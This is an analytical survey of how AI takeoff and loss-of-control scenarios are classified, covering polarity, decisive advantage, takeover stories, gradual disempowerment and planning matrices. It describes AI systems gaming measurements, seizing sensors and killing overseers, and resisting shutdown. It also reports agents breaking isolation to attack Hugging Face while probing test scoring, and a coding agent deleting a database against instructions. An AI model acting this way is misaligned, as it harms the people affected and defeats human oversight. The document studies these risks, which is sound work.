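Polarity also depends on the kind of explosion. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to favour whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States and possibly a single company. An AI-technology explosion would also need the chip industries of countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would need mining, construction and energy as well, so it would spread power most widely and give China and the Gulf states a larger role.

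### How alike the AI systems are

Takeoff scenarios also differ in how similar the advanced AI systems are to one another, which CeSIA calls homogeneity. In a homogeneous takeoff, most advanced systems are variations on the same design, while in a heterogeneous one they differ in how they work and behave. For example, two scenarios could each have ten companies with equally capable AI and differ only in whether the companies all adapted the same base model or each built its own in a different way.

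The difference could be very important for safety. If all ten systems share a dangerous flaw, they could all fail in the same week, though a repair that worked on one would probably work on the others. With ten different systems, a flaw in one would leave nine alternatives, but engineers would have ten sets of problems to find.

CeSIA expects high training costs to make AI systems more alike, because few organisations could afford to train a base model and the rest would adapt an existing one. High costs also keep the number of leading projects small, so homogeneity and polarity partly share a cause. They are still separate axes, since one company could run many very different systems, and thousands of companies could run copies of the same system.

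A scenario writer also needs to specify what "alike" means. Two systems could have the same design but very different training data, so a writer interested in shared failures should compare how the systems behave.

### How much has changed beforehand

Another axis is how AI has changed the world before some system reaches the critical threshold, roughly the level of ability at which takeoff begins. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, suggests treating this "shape prior to takeoff" separately from speed. It also raises the possibility that Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use "slow" and "fast" to describe different things, and do not really disagree about speed.

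Suppose AI passes the threshold in June 2030 and is vastly superhuman by December. In one scenario, AI has already taken over a third of office work by June, several governments have fallen over unemployment, and every army has AI advisers. In the other, hardly anyone outside the AI companies has noticed much change by June. Both takeoffs last six months, but governments in the first scenario have had years of practice, good and bad, in dealing with AI.

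Takeoff scenarios also differ in how quickly people adopt AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and reviewed by people, treats adoption as a separate source of disagreement. Someone can expect human-level AI soon and still expect hospitals, courts and factories to take decades to reorganise around it. If both expectations are right, AI could reach human level while the world still looks fairly normal.

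### A model that connects the axes

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project built a software model of how these axes affect one another. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map of the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, into which users can enter their own probabilities. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a 2021 post, explains the part of the model about takeoff, which has four outputs.

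The model's first output is whether an intelligence explosion happens. The model produces a software explosion if improvements do not get harder too quickly, if intelligence has no ceiling just above the human level, and if progress depends mainly on earlier gains in intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. It also allows a hardware explosion, in which AI produces so much better hardware that the number of AI systems explodes even if no single system gets smarter.

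The second axis is whether AI jumps to or from the human level without improving itself. This could happen if the last piece makes everything else work. Software that is 99 per cent of the way to copying a human brain, for example, presumably has far less than 99 per cent of the brain's abilities. It could also happen if few breakthroughs remain, so that each is a large part of the total. The MTAIR team counts about three major paradigms and perhaps thirty smaller breakthroughs in the history of AI, and takes "few" to mean at most two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs. Spare hardware can make such a jump much bigger, but in the model it can't cause one by itself.

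The third output, speed, depends largely on the first. If there is an explosion, the team assumes that the economy will grow roughly hyperbolically. If there isn't, it assumes a new, faster exponential rate. To estimate that rate, it starts with how much growth sped up after farming and then industry arrived, which on its own would suggest an economy that doubles every few days or weeks. It then adjusts the estimate up or down based on how hard it is to improve AI.

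The last output is whether advanced AI will be spread among many comparable systems, assuming no national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A jump makes this unlikely at first, because one project will presumably make the jump before the others. High fixed costs and secrecy also favour concentration, while easy imitation favours spread.

The team then summarised three people's publicly stated views, together with a sceptic's.

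| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence explosion** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Jump without self-improvement** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Economic growth** | Hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles every few years, or more slowly |
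| **AI spread among many systems** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three yes/no rows allow eight combinations, and the four views fall into three of them. Hanson and the sceptic differ only in the growth row, where Hanson expects the economy to double in weeks and the sceptic expects it to take years. A typology without speed would therefore group two very different futures together.

The model treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly the same thing, which the team admits is a simplification. In the team's example, more computing power raises a language model's accuracy on a test from 99 to 99.9 per cent, in line with the trend. But the more accurate language model can plan a year ahead and run a company, while the less accurate one can plan only a day ahead. The improvement is a jump if measured by usefulness, but not if measured by test scores.

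### Sixteen combinations, four in use

Rice's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sorts five people's positions by four yes/no questions. Besides the three people above, it includes Kokotajlo and Eric Drexler, who proposed that advanced AI might consist of many specialised services rather than one general agent. The question marks are Rice's.

| | Significant changes before the threshold | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity | Decisive strategic advantage |
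|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Christiano** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Kokotajlo** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Hanson** | Yes | No? | No | No |
| **Drexler** | Yes | No? | No | No? |

The four questions allow 16 combinations. If one ignores the question marks, the five positions use only four of them, because Hanson and Drexler have the same answers. Depending on how the doubtful answers are resolved, that number could range from three to five. Rice was unsure how Hanson's scenario differs from Christiano's, and noted that Kokotajlo's row should be split because he has several scenarios in mind.

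The two tables agree wherever they record the same person's position on the same question, but this is weak confirmation because Rice edited the MTAIR post. The positions also come from a few people who have argued with one another for years, and a combination of positions can be possible even if it has no prominent supporter.

Some of the gaps come from the definitions. Rice defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. Such a project would almost certainly have a decisive advantage, so the four combinations with a discontinuity and no decisive advantage make little sense. Rice also finds the opposite case "a little weird", because an actor with a decisive advantage could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards. Excluding those four as well would leave eight combinations, and the last two columns would always have the same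 answer, so one could be removed. Kokotajlo's row is the only one where the two columns differ, so they need to be separate only if his scenario is possible.

### Does a faster takeoff favour a single winner?

CeSIA gives the usual argument that takeoff speed affects whether one system pulls ahead. In a fast takeoff, the first system to improve rapidly could leave the others behind before they can respond, while a slow takeoff gives them time to catch up. The MTAIR team is more careful, noting that no project would gain on any other if progress sped up equally everywhere. But it expects AI research to speed up more than the spread of ideas and the rest of society, which would help a leader stay ahead.

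Christiano doesn't expect a single winner. As *Soft-hard takeoff* sketches his reasoning, the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could fight back fairly well.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, but argues that one project could still win. He thinks that several times since the original Industrial Revolution, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, he gives the Germany of 1939 about a 90 per cent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months should have the same effect, and technology companies often have leads that long.

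He also explains how a project could stay ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined, by using everybody's published ideas and keeping its own secret. Leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times, because people would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make a bomb. He put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at more than 30 per cent.

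Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. A project that is 30 ideas ahead has a three-year lead when everyone finds ten ideas a year, but a lead of less than four months once everyone finds a hundred a year. On his historical argument, the lead needed for dominance also falls, from 30 years to 3, so the project still has only a tenth of what it needs.

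The outcome depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project relies only on its own discoveries, all of them follow the same curve and a three-year lead stays a three-year lead, which may be enough for a decisive advantage when progress is ten times faster. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, most of its progress also helps its rivals, and its lead in years shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a company doing about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He imagined the company taking over its own government through lobbying and other means, without having to fight it.

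On the previous section's hyperbola with b = 0.5, a constant lead in time produces a growing lead in size. Suppose one economy starts at a size of 1 and another at 0.9, and each grows along that curve without learning from the other. The smaller one is always 3.6 years behind. The leader is 1.1 times as large at the start, 2.4 times as large in year 60, and 41 times as large in year 66. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 1.1.

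Forethought considers this economic route to dominance and concludes that the leading country in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to, because ideas would otherwise spread. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disagrees that it would take such an effort, arguing that if a country progressed at 100 times the normal speed, its ideas would still leak to rivals at the ordinary human pace.

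The comment is persuasive about leaks through people, but less so about rivals who use equally fast AI to study every product the leader sells. A fast takeoff probably does favour a single winner, though less reliably than the usual argument implies, and a leader who shares little could also win a slow one. Decisive advantage is therefore worth keeping as an axis separate from speed.

### What dependent axes do to a typology

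Suppose the ministry thinks a fast takeoff and a single winner each have a 50 per cent chance. If the two were independent, each of the four cells in its table would get 25 per cent. Now suppose a single winner has an 80 per cent chance in a fast takeoff and a 20 per cent chance in a slow one.

| | Single winner | Several comparable actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 40% | 10% |
| **Slow** | 10% | 40% |

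If the ministry still gives each cell equal attention, it will spend half its time on two futures that together have a 20 per cent chance. That may be right if those futures are especially dangerous or neglected, but the ministry should know that it is doing so.

If one axis depends completely on another, some combinations of their values are impossible. In the MTAIR model, the team's assumptions rule out any scenario that combines an intelligence explosion with steady exponential growth. Someone who thinks regulation could hold back the economy during an intelligence explosion would have to change the model to examine that case.

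None of the four views in the MTAIR table combines a jump with no intelligence explosion, although one of the post's four curves shows that combination and it isn't hard to imagine. One company could find the last missing piece of human-level AI, get far ahead overnight, and then discover that further improvements are very difficult. A planner who considered only the combinations that one of the four views supports would miss this scenario.

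Dependent axes also lead to double counting. If the ministry gives each scenario a point for an explosion, a point for speed and a point for a single winner, a strong software loop can earn all three points even though it is only one fact. Multiplying the probabilities as if the three were independent can instead understate the chance that they occur together. If each has a 60 per cent chance, multiplying gives about 22 per cent, but the chance would be 60 per cent if they always occurred together.

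The ministry could avoid both errors by making its estimates in order, as in the MTAIR model. It would first estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion, then the chance of a fast takeoff with and without one, and then the chance of a single winner in each of the four resulting cases. That takes seven estimates instead of three. If the ministry wants only a two-by-two table, it would do better to pair speed with how alike the systems are, because it is easy to imagine a fast takeoff with either ten copies of one model or ten different models.

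## How are futures in which humans lose control classified?

Two takeoffs could match on every axis described so far, yet people could keep control in one and lose it in the other. The ministry's question about whether people can still switch the systems off would distinguish these two cases, but it would treat every loss of control as the same. Writers have imagined scenarios ranging from a single machine taking over within days to people losing control so gradually that nobody could say in which year it happened.

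### Seven takeover scenarios

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. By 2021, AI safety researchers had written seven well-known takeover scenarios, which differ mainly on three axes. One is called speed but concerns sudden jumps, so it is really the continuity axis. Another is polarity, which here depends on the number of AI systems rather than the number of developers.

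The last is misalignment, or how the systems came to have the wrong goals. In outer misalignment, developers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to pursue it. For instance, a police system trained to reduce reported crime might make crimes harder to report. In inner misalignment, the system picks up an unrelated goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown, and behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving.

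| Scenario | Sudden jump? | Systems that take over | Misalignment | When people can no longer reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brain in a box** | Yes | One | Outer or inner | After the intelligence explosion |
| **Flash Economy** | Yes | Several | Outer | In about the second year |
| **What Failure Looks Like, part 1** | No | Many | Outer, mild | At no particular moment |
| **Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story** | No | Many | Outer, worse | When AI can control what people measure |
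| **Production Web** | No | Many | Outer, severe | When people can't stop AI from using up vital resources |
| **What Failure Looks Like, part 2** | No | Many | Inner | During a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack |
| **Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage** | No | One | Outer or inner | When one AI can defeat all its rivals |

The Flash Economy, by the researcher Andrew Critch, begins with a breakthrough that allows AI systems to plan far ahead and act on their own. Within months, several of them become superintelligent. Developers share or leak the breakthrough, so no single system gets far ahead of the others. Each one takes over much of an industry, such as construction or electricity, to maximise production and trade. To avoid fighting, groups of systems divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors.

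The first year seems wonderful. Many people get free housing and food, and the systems influence the news to keep it cheerful. By the second year everyone depends on the machine economy. Countries that try to slow it down fall behind, and the factories have defences that no human force could overcome. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out because the machines, unlike people, don't need them.

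In Christiano's *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*, AI systems spread through the economy over several years. Developers train them to make the world look good to human judges. In one early failure, a factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter that brought in no revenue. People respond with better sensors and new penalties, which work for a while and make everyone feel safer than they are. As the systems become more capable, faking good results becomes much easier than producing them. The systems then seize the sensors and kill or disempower anyone who might interfere, because that is the surest way to keep the results looking good forever.

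Fast and slow scenarios require different things to go wrong. In a fast scenario, the "brain in a box" must be capable enough to overpower the world starting with almost no resources. A slow takeover requires less capable AI because people have already given it factories and drones, but they must keep doing so for years after the first accidents. The usual explanation is competition, since anyone who stops loses money or power to those who don't. Accidents could provoke a ban, but they could also lead to patches that hide the problem, or damage the institutions that would have to respond.

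With yes/no values, the three axes give eight combinations, and the seven scenarios cover all except the combination of a sudden jump, several systems and inner misalignment. That future is easy to imagine as the Flash Economy with systems that each picked up some odd goal in training. *Production Web*, part 1 of *What Failure Looks Like* and the factory story share one combination and differ only in their degree of misalignment. The degree matters a great deal, because in part 1 there is perhaps an even chance that the AI systems leave some people alone, whereas *Production Web* almost certainly ends in extinction.

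Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance how likely different scenarios were, supposing that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, the researchers gave 16 per cent to some version of the brain in a box, 18 per cent to part 1 of *What Failure Looks Like*, 16 per cent to part 2, 26 per cent to war and misuse together, and about a quarter to everything else. The survey predates the current generation of AI, but even then the researchers didn't regard a sudden takeover as the standard case.

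### Losing control without a takeover

In part 1 of *What Failure Looks Like*, people keep handing decisions over to AI until they have few left to make, and nobody seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how this could happen even if AI improved steadily and no AI system plotted against anyone.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy, but the paper argues that the main reason is that none of these systems could run without people. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, so even dictators have a reason to keep the public reasonably content. Cultures needed people too, since an ideology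 that ruined its followers used to disappear along with them.

AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove these protections. Companies would replace workers because their competitors were doing it, and former workers would have less to spend. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters might try to protect their jobs by law, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this interaction makes the process particularly hard to stop.

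The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over an economy that mostly serves AI. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than ever but have little power in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI can outbid them. Wages would be a poor warning of either. In one simple model the paper illustrates, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

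The misalignment axis can't be used to classify this kind of future. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, humanity as a whole could still lose control because the economy or the state had drifted away from human interests. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a related distinction between causes of catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

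Her mechanism comes from systems analysis, which studies how parts of a system affect one another. A small fault spreads from one part to others, as when one trading error sets off a chain of automated trades. Other failures add to it, and each leaves the system a little more fragile. Past some threshold, a shock that society would once have absorbed causes it to collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and nobody can tell real documents from fakes.

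Both papers describe slow change, but with different endings. Kasirzadeh's scenario builds gradually to a sudden, catastrophic crash. Relative disempowerment needs no crash, and the economy could be booming when it is complete. A crash might not count as loss of control in the strict sense, because the AI systems could fail along with the power grid, leaving neither humans nor machines in charge.

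The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh suggests ways to set the critical threshold, such as expert consensus and past trends, but gives no values. Ten years of minor AI accidents without a collapse could mean that society is coping or that it is close to the threshold.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in both gradual accounts hardly fight back. He argues that the feedback loops in these accounts make things worse and that almost nothing counteracts them. Disruptive technology has often led to revolt. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens now are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and American screenwriters have already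 gone on strike over it.

He also expects adoption to differ between countries. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while China's Communist Party can control both deployment and what people hear about it. Countries are therefore more likely to follow different paths than to slide into disempowerment together, and some may see open conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

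People can also react to AI that doesn't exist yet, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI's development. The social singularity could come before the breakthrough and even prevent it. If the two events are partly independent, there are four kinds of future, depending on which of them occur. In one, society changes radically in response to a superintelligence that never arrives.

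This is a good objection to any scenario in which nobody resists, but it is weaker against gradual loss of control in general. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens whose resistance to surveillance causes their governments to watch them more closely, so resistance can be part of the loss of control. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, so the history is better evidence that people will revolt than that they will win.

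Uneven adoption helps only if the slower countries can survive competition with the faster ones, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. If Europe protected its workers for twenty years and stayed rich and secure, that would be strong evidence against their view. If it fell behind and then dropped those protections, they would only have delayed the loss of control. Jedlička concedes that the world could follow the gradual path for a long time before a revolt, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that AI systems could attempt a takeover whatever the public does.

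### How severe, and how hard to undo

Governments also need to classify loss of control right after an accident, before anyone knows the outcome. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows that official definitions disagree on what counts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* uses the narrower meaning given in the first section, which requires "no clear path to regaining control". When a coding system deleted a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, that was arguably a loss of control under the European definition but not under the report's.

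The playbook proposes three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is hard, and perhaps very costly, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

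Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. This is the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, that a 2011 US risk assessment used to classify cyberattacks on data as national-level events. The same assessment used a $100 million threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that opened a dam could therefore cause enough damage to count as a national-level event under the US assessment but still be classified as a deviation by Stix and colleagues.

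Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what writers mean by loss of control, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. Four of these end in extinction, and the others include pandemics, war and infrastructure failures. Even the least costly comes to about $30 billion, which is too much for a deviation, the only degree of loss of control that anyone has observed so far.

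The graph's severity and persistence axes both use the same cost estimate, which hides some important cases where the two differ. For example, a copy of an AI system that nobody can find or delete, but which has done little damage yet, would be low on severity and high on persistence. This is close to what many people would call a loss of control, but a graph based on cost would put it next to a minor software fault.

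Money is an even worse measure of gradual disempowerment, since economic output could grow throughout. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. That is reasonable for a guide to emergencies, but their three degrees therefore cover only some of the ways humans could lose control.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) first classifies cases by persistence, meaning whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, because the answer changes what a government should do. If it would be impossible, the only useful work is to limit beforehand what an AI system could attack. If it would be extremely costly, responders can still contain the system and neutralise the threat. The paper divides these manageable cases into accidental ones, which call for automatic circuit breakers, and adversarial ones, which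 call for measures that escalate in steps. This classification passes the decision test from the first section better than the cost threshold does, although responders may not know in the first hours whether they can regain control.

### Eight cells for planners

An emergency planner can also choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note that British planners prepared for an influenza pandemic but faced COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. They want governments to test their capabilities, such as the ability to cut off a deployed model, against many different crises.

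Futures in which humans lose control are classified on three yes/no axes. *Concentration* is whether few or many actors have the AI or access to it. *Harm type* is whether the harm is tangible. The third axis is whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, has taken place. Each of the eight combinations is meant to have one scenario, the most severe if several fit. Some of the futures described above fit these combinations well, and invented examples can illustrate the remaining combinations.

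| | No recursive self-improvement | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated, tangible** | One company's agents disable several power grids | Brain in a box |
| **Concentrated, intangible** | Most governments rely on one model, which slants their decisions | One superintelligent adviser decides everything and officials just sign |
| **Diffuse, tangible** | Society collapses after years of smaller AI failures | Flash Economy, if its systems improve themselves |
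| **Diffuse, intangible** | Relative disempowerment | Self-improving systems run the world while people live comfortably without influence |

A single future can move between cells. Relative disempowerment becomes tangible once people can't afford food, and a future in any row can move to the right if AI starts to improve itself.

The axes don't include the kind of misalignment, and they cover speed only indirectly, through self-improvement. Leaving out the kind of misalignment makes sense because officials urgently trying to shut down a system don't need to know which training error caused its behaviour. Leaving out speed is probably a bigger problem for planners, because a power failure that develops over six minutes calls for different capabilities than the same failure developing over six months.

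The selection also favours dramatic events. Mengesha and colleagues prefer scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harms where they can, because it is easier to tell when such a crisis begins. Gradual disempowerment has neither, so the intangible half of the table is harder to fill with scenarios a crisis team could respond to. Mengesha and colleagues use the same method for concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. The four classes have 32 cells in total, but they give the size of their library as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so a few cells are presumably empty.

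In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against the scenarios. Twelve of the 13 had no substitute in at least one loss-of-control scenario, so a government that lacked any one of them could expect its whole response to that scenario to fail. Scenarios within a class differed about as much as the classes did from one another, which suggests that the axes matter more to planners than the name of the threat. These results are very tentative because the team did the rating itself and rated each capability at most twice.

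### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

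The incident is real and well documented, but it is surprisingly hard to classify.

| Scheme | Where the attack belongs | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeover axes** | Not a takeover; at most an early warning of one | Whether similar systems later gain real power |
| **Decisive or accumulative risk** | Not decisive; possibly one small step in an accumulation | Whether it left society weaker or better prepared |
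| **Gradual disempowerment** | Mostly outside it | Whether companies give agents more authority anyway |
| **European code of practice** | Loss of control | Whether one failure shows that people can't "reliably" direct a model |
| **International AI Safety Report** | Probably not loss of control | Whether there was a clear path to regaining control during the attack |
| **Three degrees** | Probably a deviation | Whether the damage stayed below $1.4 billion |
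| **Costly or impossible to regain control** | Probably below both levels | How much the containment cost |
| **Crisis-planning axes** | Concentrated, tangible, no recursive self-improvement | Whether stolen or exposed data is a tangible harm |

The attack resembles the case of the factory that colluded with its auditors, because in both the systems focused on how people measured them. This suggests outer misalignment but doesn't prove it, because agents that had learned to pursue a high score for its own sake could have behaved identically in July to agents that needed one to reach some other goal.

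The incident is also hard to classify by polarity. It was unipolar if one counts developers, since all the agents came from one company, but if one counts agents, hundreds acted together. A planner using the scheme of Mengesha and colleagues could also classify the attack as an unintended, concentrated and autonomous cyber threat instead of a loss of control, and would then compare it with a different set of scenarios.

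Under the accumulative hypothesis, a break-in like this could be one of the small shocks that wear down trust in digital systems, while Jedlička's criticism of the hypothesis suggests it could instead provoke resistance that changes how companies develop AI. Which reading is right depends on what people did after July, so nobody could have classified the attack on the day it ended.

Cost is probably the least informative measure here. If 700 agents had joined the attack and done $1 million of damage, it would fall into the same one of the three degrees as a single faulty program that did the same damage. Yet the cooperation among agents that should have been isolated is the most worrying part of METR's findings. Writers on takeover scenarios list interaction between AI systems as an extra variable, but it isn't needed to distinguish any of the seven scenarios, and none of the other schemes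 has an axis for it.

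## How are sets of AI scenarios built from axes?

A typology's authors choose its axes, such as cooperation among AI agents, before they write any stories. They list what could vary, choose which variables to keep, and then choose which combinations get a scenario. The simplest sets use every combination of two axes. Others start from nine or more axes and discard nearly all the combinations.

### Two axes and four cells

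In October 2024 the OECD (2024) gathered governments, business groups and trade unions for a day and a half of informal talks on AI governance, structured around four scenarios. Much of the material came from an expert group. According to an OECD summary (2025), the group had spent its first year analysing and prioritising more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy needs.

The OECD used a two-by-two matrix to guide its scenarios. One axis was safety and responsibility, and the other was inclusion and access, or roughly who gets to use AI and benefit from it. The OECD chose these axes to reflect the main strands of the global debate on AI policy.

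| | Wide access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Ideal: trustworthy AI that benefits everyone | Suboptimal |
| **Unsafe** | Suboptimal | Worst case |

In one suboptimal future, for example, rich countries might test every powerful model thoroughly but share few of them. In the other, every school and clinic might have AI that nobody has tested properly.

The matrix is easy to explain to diplomats, but each axis has a good end and a bad end. The ideal cell is obviously better than the worst one, so the only comparison that requires thought is between the two cells that combine a good end with a bad one. The axes also describe what governments are trying to achieve, whereas scenarios are usually defined as driven by forces outside the planner's control.

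These axes suit a meeting about goals but would help an emergency planner much less, because they don't cover how capable AI is, how quickly it improves or which country leads. Participants did discuss jobs, competition and shifts in global power, but as themes common to all four scenarios.

### Nine yes/no parameters

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios for policymakers, developed from a much longer list. Their employer, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has published the method in unusual detail, including the variables it rejected and some of the rules it used to discard combinations.

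The team chose morphological analysis because it can handle more than two axes. Norwegian security planners had already used it, and the British government used it to build a set of AI scenarios for 2030.

The team reports 25 candidate parameters, although its tables list only 22. Each candidate had to be important enough to change major decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go. The team kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another and neither too far "upstream" nor too far "downstream" in the chain of causes. For example, a global recession is upstream because it matters mainly by leaving AI companies short of money, while job losses are downstream because they depend largely on how well AI works without supervision.

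| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| **Economically useful agents** | AI reliably does well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average paying jobs |
| **Automated AI research** | AI could speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses it for that |
| **Guardrails against misuse** | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, such as attacks that kill over a million people |
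| **Scalable alignment** | A known method reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work accurately |
| **Narrow American lead** | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| **Clear front-runner** | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| **Powerful open-weight models** | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 computing operations |
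| **US–China arms race** | Both governments have launched big projects, such as investments above $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| **Multilateral safety agreement** | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful or dangerous models |

Most of these definitions are precise enough for two people to agree on the answer. The cutoff for a clear lead, which the imaginary ministry left undefined, is twelve months here. The drawback is that leads of eleven and thirteen months count as different worlds, while leads of thirteen months and five years count as the same one.

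### Counting what the rules remove

Nine yes/no parameters give 2^9 = 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and triplets of answers instead of reading through every combination. This saves a lot of work, because rejecting one pair removes a quarter of all combinations and rejecting one triplet removes an eighth.

It published four exclusion rules. The numbers below come from applying them in order.

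| Rule: discard a future with... | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| *(Start)* | | 512 |
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment | 128 | 384 |
| No automated AI research, but an arms race | 64 | 320 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no safety agreement | 40 | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models and one of the two answers on guardrails | 70 | 210 |

Of the 512 combinations, 256 have automated AI research, and the first two rules remove none of these. Of the other 256, those rules keep only the quarter with scalable alignment and no arms race, or 64, so 320 remain in total. The front-runner rule then removes one in eight of those, and the open-weight rule removes one in four of the rest, leaving 210. The order of the rules affects the intermediate totals but not the final one.

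The rules are justified in different ways. The first removes futures in which AI never automates its own research and there is no scalable alignment. The team reasons that AI is less likely to become very capable and agentic without this automation, so alignment matters less. That would be a good reason to merge the futures with and without scalable alignment, which gives the same count. Deleting those without it leaves only futures in which AI stays limited and yet someone has solved the problem of aligning superhuman systems, which is probably the less plausible half.

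The second rule is the political claim that AI would not become enough of a national security priority for an arms race without rapid gains from automated research. One objection is Jedlička's point that people react to AI that doesn't exist yet. Two governments could each spend $10 billion because they mistakenly expect automated research.

The explanation of the third rule mistakenly describes a "narrow" American lead as at least a year, when the parameter defines it as less than a year. Under that definition, the rule makes sense if the front-runner is American, since a company can't be a year ahead of everyone and also less than a year ahead of China. But an American developer that is behind China is also less than a year ahead of it, so the rule deletes every future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of the world and no safety agreement exists. The team may have thought such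 futures implausible, but it doesn't give that as a reason.

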